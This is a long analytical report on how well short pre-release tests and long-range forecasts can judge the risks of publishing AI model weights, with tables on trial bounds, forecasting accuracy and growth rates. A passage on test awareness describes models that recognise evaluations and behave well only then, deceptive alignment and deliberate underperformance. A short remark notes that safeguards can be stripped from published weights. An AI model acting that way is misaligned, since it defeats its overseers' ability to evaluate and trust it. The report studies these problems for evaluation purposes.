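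The trial does not give the same assurance about later models. The set of models changed during the trial because participants started using GPT-5 after it came out on day 28, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 accounts for the small number of participants and the variation between tasks, but not for better models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. A developer can cite the result as a baseline for mid-2025, but would need a new trial to claim the same upper limit for a model released today.

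Benchmark results had suggested more danger than the laboratory results did. Leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Surrogates can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. The laboratory tasks were also surrogates, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and the participants never had to combine the separate steps into one project.

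### What changes once the weights are public

After testing ends, people can improve a published model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. Removing its safeguards can take only minutes. Adding ability is harder, and OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking barely improved it. But a weakness found in testing may not last. In the biology trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which held people back when they assembled DNA. Hong and colleagues note that Biomni Lab, a newer system with specialised biological training, makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. Because Biomni Lab is a separate system, this doesn't show how much any tested model improved. However, anyone who has a model's weights can try the same kind of training, and tests before release cannot measure the result.

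Users change as well. In the biology trial, some participants barely used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suspect that getting good help takes more prompting skill than people gained from four hours of training. If so, the same model could become more useful as its users learn. Long experiments on other digital services have found effects that grew over time. Sigerson and colleagues cite one in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard, and the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

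Averages are misleading because attackers adapt deliberately. A model that refuses 99% of harmful test prompts gives little protection against someone who keeps rephrasing a request until it works and then shares the wording. Short trials also tend to leave out the people who matter most here. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a brief experiment over-represents a platform's most active users and can miss others entirely. Similarly, a trial of law-abiding volunteers contains no criminals, so we can only assume that its result applies to them.

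A model may also behave differently when something in a prompt marks it as a test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the extreme case, a system that appears to share its developers' aims during training but reveals other priorities once deployed. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab had Apollo Research check whether the model was aware of being tested.

The 3/*n* rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *q* of test runs and always behaves well in those. Only (1 − *q*)*n* runs then provide any information about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound becomes

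3 / ((1 − *q*)*n*).

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 300 clean runs give only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs sets a bound. The problem is most serious for tests of conduct, such as whether a model sabotages its work, but it also affects tests of ability if a model does worse on purpose. Fine-tuning a model to score as highly as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, probably reduces the risk of deliberate underperformance, because the training rewards correct answers.

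Even a perfect test of a single model would miss some harms, because they come from many people using many models. Grey and Segerie call these systemic risks and write that they "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". Their examples include people losing skills they hand over to AI and the public finding it harder to tell true from false, both of which could happen even if each answer a model gives is harmless.

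An experiment at Facebook illustrates how slowly such effects can appear, though it tested a change to a news feed and not an AI model. For a random group of users, the company removed some measures of quality, including one that detected clickbait, from the system that ranked posts. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, so a one-month test would have given the wrong direction for the long-run effect.

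Facebook could detect the reversal because it had a comparison group. Once a model's weights are public, researchers can't randomly assign people to a group that the release doesn't affect. If a slow social harm appears, they will struggle to tell how much of it the release caused.

### What short tests do well

Reversals like Facebook's seem to be rare. Most of the experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues thought that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction, and that published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals are more interesting to write about. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of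 Netflix data with results measured at 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, although the predictions failed to identify at least a fifth of the changes that Netflix would have adopted based on the 63-day results.

This record supports the use of short tests, but it comes mainly from adjustments to existing products over weeks or months. Sigerson and colleagues note that early results can be poor predictors for new products and radical changes, among other cases. They also note that platforms usually stop obviously bad changes early, which leaves less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. The record is therefore most relevant to a model that closely resembles earlier ones, and to effects that appear soon. It provides little evidence about a model with an ability that no public model has had.

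Short tests can also be checked in ways that long-run predictions can't. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants began work. An independent statistician assigned the groups using an auditable procedure, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. Another team could run the same tasks with a newer model to see whether the result changes. A company that dislikes the result can't easily dispute how many participants finished, though it can still dispute the method.

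A short test can also largely rule out a danger that would appear quickly. In the last row of the table, three clean months cut the probability of a fast hazard from 50% to 9%. CAST followed patients for only ten months on average, but it overturned years of medical practice because it measured deaths instead of irregular heartbeats. Similarly, for AI, a trial that measures whether people complete a dangerous task is more informative than a quiz about the task, even if both take the same time.

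Bad results are also much more informative than clean ones. It takes 300 clean runs to bring the upper bound on a harm rate down to 1%, but a single verified attack proves that the model can carry it out. A developer who finds such an attack before releasing the weights can still keep them private.

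## How quickly does forecast accuracy fall as the horizon lengthens?

Short tests leave slow harms largely unmeasured, so anyone who wants to account for them has to rely on forecasts. The value of a forecast for 2040 depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Researchers have good data for horizons of up to about five years, and one small study with scores at 25 years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney knew of no dataset of forecasts for more than a century ahead when he wrote *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022).

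### Forecasts of one to five years

The best-known study is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked each expert an average of 17 questions about each of four countries, two inside the expert's field and two outside it. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a ruling party would lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it. The answers covered every possibility, so he knew how well random guessing would do.

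He scored the forecasts in two ways. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. The table shows the book's scores, as quoted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, converted into percentages.

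| | One to two years ahead | Mostly three to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: typical gap between probability and frequency | 15 points | 16 points |
| Experts: share of variation in outcomes predicted | 16% | 13% |
| Non-experts: typical gap | 15 points | 14 points |
| Non-experts: share of variation predicted | 14% | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, agrees that accuracy fell but found the drop smaller than he had assumed. The experts predicted only about a sixth of the variation even at one or two years, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

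The rate of decline also depends on who is forecasting. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, most questions had horizons of one to six months, but some ran for more than a year. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly as likely to be on the wrong side of 50% as on the right side. The best performers, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Open Philanthropy notes that these results are compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer periods, although the project did not test longer horizons.

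### Forecasts of 25 years

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored two sets of forecasts from Tetlock's original project, some of which came due only in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 states or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 answered the same question about a similar list, and also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being accurate.

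The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The benchmark in the table is the score from always forecasting the rate at which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

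| Horizon | Nuclear: benchmark | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Borders: benchmark | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders. Comparing them with the benchmark's errors is more informative, because it is easy to score well on events that rarely happen within five years. As the horizon lengthened from 10 to 25 years, the nuclear experts' error rose from about a third of the benchmark's to half. For borders, it rose from about two-thirds to nearly nine-tenths, so the forecasters lost most of their advantage over the benchmark.

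Experts predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons better than non-experts did, but they were no better at predicting border changes. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired the weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped only with nuclear weapons because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, whereas nobody has comparable principles for predicting secession.

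The study shows that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Only 15 of the 47 participants were nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale moved in steps of ten points, so a forecaster who thought an event had a 3% chance had to write zero. Zeros made up 65% of the answers.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are even harder to score. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A single outcome can't show whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky. The same participants gave probabilities for the next 100 years, averaging 40% among experts and 42% among non-experts, and those forecasts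 come due in 2097.

### Forecasts that nobody has scored

Most long-range forecasts have no record of how accurate they were. Muehlhauser looked for systematic evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, found only a few, and judged them all seriously flawed. He then commissioned another evaluation, which aimed to cover at least 400 forecasts, and found its results difficult to learn from as well.

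Much of the difficulty in measuring long-range accuracy comes from how the original forecasts were made. A group in 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities to their claims, so nobody can tell whether being right half the time was a good or bad result. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most prominent exercises he examined ever went back to check the results.

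Evaluators also make errors when they score forecasts. A 1975 forecast predicted which antennas would make up the Earth's deep-space communication stations in 1985. The commissioned study scored it as 13 years off because the stations had already reached that state in 1972, although the forecast was about what would exist in 1985. The study also counted as wrong a 1978 prediction that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990, when the true figure was 58.5%.

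These problems weaken the 2013 conclusion by Fye and co-authors that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Tarsney cites that result as a reason for pessimism, but Muehlhauser does not find the study's model of a random guess convincing. The record shows poor accuracy in particular cases, such as ordinary forecasters' predictions about a year ahead and predictions about borders 25 years ahead. For most forecasts beyond ten years, it shows neither success nor failure, so it is unclear how much weight they deserve, but this is not evidence that they deserve none.

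### How much weight a noisy forecast deserves

A standard formula turns a forecast's reliability into a weight. Before anyone forecasts the long-run effect of an act, suppose we expect that effect to be *m*, with variance σ². A forecast *L* then equals the true effect plus a random error, or noise, with variance τ². If both quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate of the effect is

*m* + *w*(*L* − *m*), where *w* = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

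The weight *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. If we had no prior reason to expect good effects more than bad ones, *m* is zero and the estimate is *wL*. A developer adds this estimate to the short-run benefit *S* when deciding whether to release.

Now suppose that the noise variance grows in proportion to time and equals the prior variance at five years. After *t* years τ² is σ² × *t*/5, and the weight becomes

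*w* = 5 / (5 + *t*).

This gives a forecast a weight of 0.83 at one year, 0.5 at five years and 0.17 at 25 years. But its influence on the decision is that weight multiplied by the stakes, which may grow over time. The stakes in the table start at 1 in the first year.

| Horizon | Weight | Influence if stakes grow with the square root of time | Influence if stakes grow in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|---|
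| 1 year | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 1.12 | 2.50 |
| 25 years | 0.17 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| 100 years | 0.05 | 0.48 | 4.76 |

Long-run effects become negligible only if the weight falls faster than the stakes rise. That eventually happens in the third column but never in the fourth, where the influence levels off near 5. The decision flipped at a weight of 0.04 in the invented example of a release with a short-run benefit of 2 and a forecast harm of 50. At the rate assumed here, the weight takes 120 years to fall that far, so a forecast harm of that size less than 120 years away would still stop the release. If the noise matched the prior variance after one year instead of five, the weight would reach 0.04 after 24 years.

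The example also holds the prior variance fixed, but an act whose effects could compound has a wider range of plausible results at 25 years than at one. If that range widens as quickly as the noise, the weight does not fall. The formula can also discount a forecast twice, because a careful forecaster may have already moved the probability towards the base rate to allow for ignorance. That adjustment makes much of the same correction, and the formula should not repeat it.

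### Whether long-run effects drop out

Philosophers have compared falling predictability with rising stakes over far longer periods, in a debate about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our effects on the far future. Tarsney asks whether longtermism survives the objection that those effects are too hard to predict. He considers acts meant to put the world into a better state that then lasts, and his main example is reducing the risk of human extinction. In simplified form, the expected long-run gain from such an act is

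*p* ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

Here *p* is how much the act raises the chance of reaching the better state, *v*(*t*) is the extra value of being in that state at time *t*, and *r* is the yearly rate at which later events cancel the difference. Later events can do this by ending the better state or by bringing it about even without the act.

Tarsney models *v* in two ways. In the first, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, so *v* is constant and the gain is *pv*/*r*. In the second, people settle other star systems, and value grows with the cube of time as they reach more resources. If we ignore the delay before settlement begins, *v*(*t*) = *kt*³ and the gain is 6*pk*/*r*⁴. Halving *r* doubles the gain in the first model and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

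The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk with spending it on a health programme that yields 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney assumes that the $1 million would lower the chance of extinction in the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. In the settlement model, reducing extinction risk still does more good if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, meaning that the difference lasts more than about 7,400 years on average.

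Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for longtermism, because even a small chance that *r* is very low adds a lot to the expected value. In an invented example, a difference has a 99% chance of lasting 20 years and a 1% chance of lasting 10,000. It lasts about 120 years on average, and 100 of those years come from the 1% chance. Tarsney finds the case robust for people willing to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. For other people, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

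In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) doubts that long-run effects outweigh short-run ones in most decisions. One of his reasons is what he calls rapid diminution, where the probability of a large long-run impact often falls much faster than its size grows. If an act's long-run effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than 50 is below one in a million, and astronomically large benefits add almost nothing to the average.

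Thorstad supports this with studies of events whose effects faded. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Other researchers claim very long-lasting effects, such as lower social trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are rare, that many are disputed, and that most concern events whose short-run effects were about as important as their long-run effects.

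He treats poor forecasting separately and calls it "washing out". When there is little evidence about the far future, an act that might do great good is about as likely to do great harm, and the two largely cancel in the average. He links this to as-if discounting, a model by the economists Gabaix and Laibson in which noisy forecasts lead people to act as though they cared less about later years. The weighting formula has the same effect.

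Tarsney and Thorstad differ in their assumptions about how long the effects of an action last. Tarsney's result requires a real chance that a difference made today will last for thousands of years, whereas Thorstad thinks most differences fade within decades. They are closer on extinction, because a species that survives an asteroid can go on surviving for a very long time. Thorstad accepts that long-run benefits may have justified the Space Guard Survey, which mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. But Tarsney also intends his model to cover better institutions and moral values, and Thorstad's evidence that effects fade counts against the model in those cases.

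Persistence is also different from irreversibility. Nobody could undo the bombing of Hiroshima or bring back the dead, but by the mid-1950s the city's population had returned to its pre-war level. Likewise, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, but that alone doesn't show that the consequences will last or grow.

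## How do errors in AI forecasts differ from errors in other forecasts?

The forecasters in Tetlock's studies made predictions about elections, borders and nuclear weapons. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs forecasts about AI, and those forecasts may be wrong in different ways. The clearest test is to have the same people forecast AI and other subjects at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, did this in 2022.

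### The same people on AI and on climate technology

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They worked through 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. Four concerned what AI systems could do: solve competition problems (MATH), pass multiple-choice exams (MMLU), answer questions about long texts (QuALITY), and reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

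| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so the table is better read as one large surprise than as four separate ones. The superforecasters' figures would give all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 only if the outcomes were unrelated.

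Forecasts about other technologies can also be far off. The same superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

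Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. A developer can extend a trend in benchmark scores in the same way, but no comparable series of past measurements exists for the harm that open models cause.

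The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about various catastrophes by 2100. A good record over three years therefore doesn't yet help anyone choose between two people who disagree about 2100. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030 and will show whether accuracy over eight years is any more informative.

### Whether forecasters consistently underestimate capability

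Before the tournament ended, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had already seen AI exceed forecasts. In August 2021 his research group offered prizes for predicting the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 30, 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the predicted distributions. AI also improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in video, but more slowly than forecast at resisting deliberately altered images.

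When progress comes in jumps, whether a forecast proves too optimistic or too pessimistic can depend on its deadline. The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had fallen due one day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the forecasters would have been too optimistic.

Contests of this kind are also asymmetric because a record score cannot fall. The MATH record stood at 6.9% when the contest opened, so a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Big misses on a new, hard benchmark will nearly always be underestimates. The result's position within a forecaster's stated range is therefore fairer evidence than the size of the miss.

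By that measure, some forecasters soon improved. Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he rates the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, slightly above himself. The paid forecasters from his original contest again missed badly on MMLU.

More recent forecasts still tend to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score meant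 solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them, so the result is less dramatic than it looks.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, scored the predictions she had made in January 2026. By mid-August she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while progress in video and practical organisation was roughly on track. No AI agent had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes also makes them easier for AI systems.

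Researchers have found that forecasters tend to underestimate AI capability, but this tendency varies with the skill and the forecaster. Forecasts in other fields can also err in a consistent direction, as the climate forecasts show. A developer could correct for the tendency by expecting faster progress than forecasters do, but this would not always count against a release. Faster progress means that users may find better ways to enhance a published model, but also that other models will overtake it sooner, which shortens the period in which its release makes a difference.

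### Whether capability runs ahead of its effects

Forecasters might underestimate how fast AI benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how soon AI will affect the world. Results from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament seem to support this. Its questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that error could have been due to chance. The errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so no overall bias was visible.

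Prieto doubts that these other measures are very informative about the effects of AI. Several questions concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most answers also came in before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The tournament's AI forecasts scored 0.70 on average, on a scale where zero means doing no better than spreading probability evenly across the possible range. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. AI may be harder to predict, or these questions may have attracted less effort, and Prieto can't tell which. An earlier set of 11 numerical AI questions scored 1.77, and Metaculus reported that its AI forecasts as a whole clearly beat naive baselines. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell with longer horizons, but he mostly compared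 questions of less than a year with questions of about two years. That range is too narrow to show whether AI forecasts lose accuracy faster than others.

A more direct test of the gap came from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped to analyse the answers, reported these results:

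| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
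| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were close on two of the benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their errors about the wider world were proportionally larger and ran in opposite directions. Public concern grew less than they expected, which fits the idea that effects lag behind capability. But revenue was nearly double their forecast, even though most of them already expected AI to advance very quickly and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her own answers to the same survey were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

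The respondents were also too confident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual value. The revenue ranges contained it 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for the other measures in the table.

Revenue and public concern are still only distant proxies for harm. The survey's closest measure of danger was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. But the rating is the company's judgement of what its models could do, which may be deliberately cautious, and it doesn't count attacks.

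High scores don't guarantee useful results either. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a controlled trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the trial in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction. Delays between an invention and its effects also occurred before AI. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably.

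These results show that capability and impact can diverge, but not which will grow faster. So even a developer with an accurate forecast of benchmark scores will be unsure about the benefits and harms of a release.

### How small errors in a growth rate compound

The survey's revenue forecasts were too low mainly because respondents underestimated the rate of growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have produced only $19.2 billion.

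An error like this gets worse with time. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

Compare doubling every seven months with doubling every four:

| Time ahead | Growth if it doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| Two years | 11-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |
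| Five years | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | 86 |

Realistic readings of METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, give very different growth rates. The horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that growth may have sped up since. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days when the trend starts in 2023, and 89 days when it starts in 2024. Extended for five years, the 89-day trend ends more than 2,000 times higher than the 196-day trend, although both come from the same set of measurements.

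Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four metrics, one of which was METR's. Models trained to reason at length before answering have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Forecasters still have to judge whether the faster rate will continue, because they can't determine that from a line fitted to past scores.

METR's tasks will not soon show whether the length of tasks AI can complete is growing 3.3-fold or 8-fold a year. A year of reliable measurements would be enough to tell, but METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already "at least 16 hours". The tasks also come largely from software, so even a reliable trend would not show how quickly AI is improving at laboratory work or at planning a crime.

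The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) show how hard it is for people to choose a rate of progress. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest task that an AI system could complete 80% of the time took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Those forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's older trend. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

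The experts' longer forecast implied a sharp slowdown. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but if task length kept doubling every seven months from the 3.4 hours they forecast for the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in about nine months. Some of the experts may have had good reasons to expect a plateau, but the panel's two forecasts assume quite different growth rates, since the first extends the old trend for eight months and the second nearly abandons it.

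An 86-fold error is less alarming when expressed as a date, because the slower trend reaches in eight years and nine months whatever the faster one reaches in five years. A forecast of how capable AI will be in 2031 can be wrong by a factor of 86, yet both trends may give the same answer about whether a dangerous ability will arrive within ten years. Published weights remain available for all of that time, so whether the ability will arrive within that period is often the question that matters for release.

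Errors in growth rates do affect how much weight a forecast deserves. The earlier weighting formula assumed that the variance of a forecast's errors grows in proportion to time. If the growth rate is wrong, the error in the logarithm of the forecast grows in proportion to time, and so its variance grows with the square of time. Suppose again that this variance equals the prior variance after five years. On the logarithmic scale the weight becomes

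*w* = 25 / (25 + *t*²),

with *t* now in years. At ten years it is 0.20, where the earlier formula gave 0.33, and at 25 years it is 0.04 instead of 0.17. This makes distant forecasts look much weaker, but as before, the weight need not fall if the prior variance widens just as quickly.

Forecast errors compound wherever something grows exponentially, as in an epidemic. AI forecasts differ in how soon these errors become large. Suppose forecasters expect something slower to double every 42 months when it actually doubles every 24. After five years, their forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.1. The same proportional mistake about METR's time horizon makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 86. Researchers have measured errors in growth rates over about a year, but nobody has yet checked a five-year forecast of the time horizon.

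### Predicting something that nobody has defined

Many long-range AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. The definition a forecaster uses can change the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and co-authors, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues use this 69-year gap to argue that much apparent disagreement about timing comes from people predicting different things.

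Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing precise criteria, but these usually describe an easier target. The Metaculus community's median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, and Sarma and colleagues note that its criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition, which requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happens.

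A vote of the panel will settle that question. The 2022 tournament took a similar approach when it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Both outcomes can be checked, but forecasters have to predict what other people will say about AI as well as what AI will do.

Ambiguity affects forecasts over a single year too. The AI Digest survey had a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category from its framework a few months later, so nobody could score the answers. Cotra predicted that an AI system might write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By August 2026 AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people told her the systems could not explain the results well enough to write the papers. She was unsure how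 to score the prediction.

Disputed definitions also make changes in forecasts hard to interpret. The Metaculus date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in 2026, and the dates in expert surveys have also moved earlier. But in late 2025, after a year of rapid benchmark gains, some prominent forecasters moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030. A person can be impressed by the latest scores and still decide that more than high scores will be needed. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later.

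The effect of wording on forecasters' answers is well measured, but the accuracy of those answers is unknown because no forecast of AGI has come true and many of the deadlines are still ahead. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 older predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts', or from those that had already failed. Vague targets are also common outside AI. One 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "reliable weather forecasts". A developer can avoid much of this vagueness by asking about narrower events, such as whether a model will let novices complete a particular laboratory procedure.

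### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about AI can affect what they predict, because they can influence the people who build and regulate it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, and may also prompt regulation. This is plausible but still conjecture, since nobody can observe how AI would have progressed without the forecasts.

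The best historical example is Moore's Law, which started as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. Companies then adopted it as a planning target, because any company that fell behind would lose to competitors. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". So this difference is not unique to AI either, and in this case the feedback made the trend easier to predict.

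The AI Digest survey suggests that forecasters are bad at allowing for how developers will behave. Some respondents thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI lists this expectation among the likely reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned that companies were training their models specifically to do well on the test, and the median forecast was 7 points too high.

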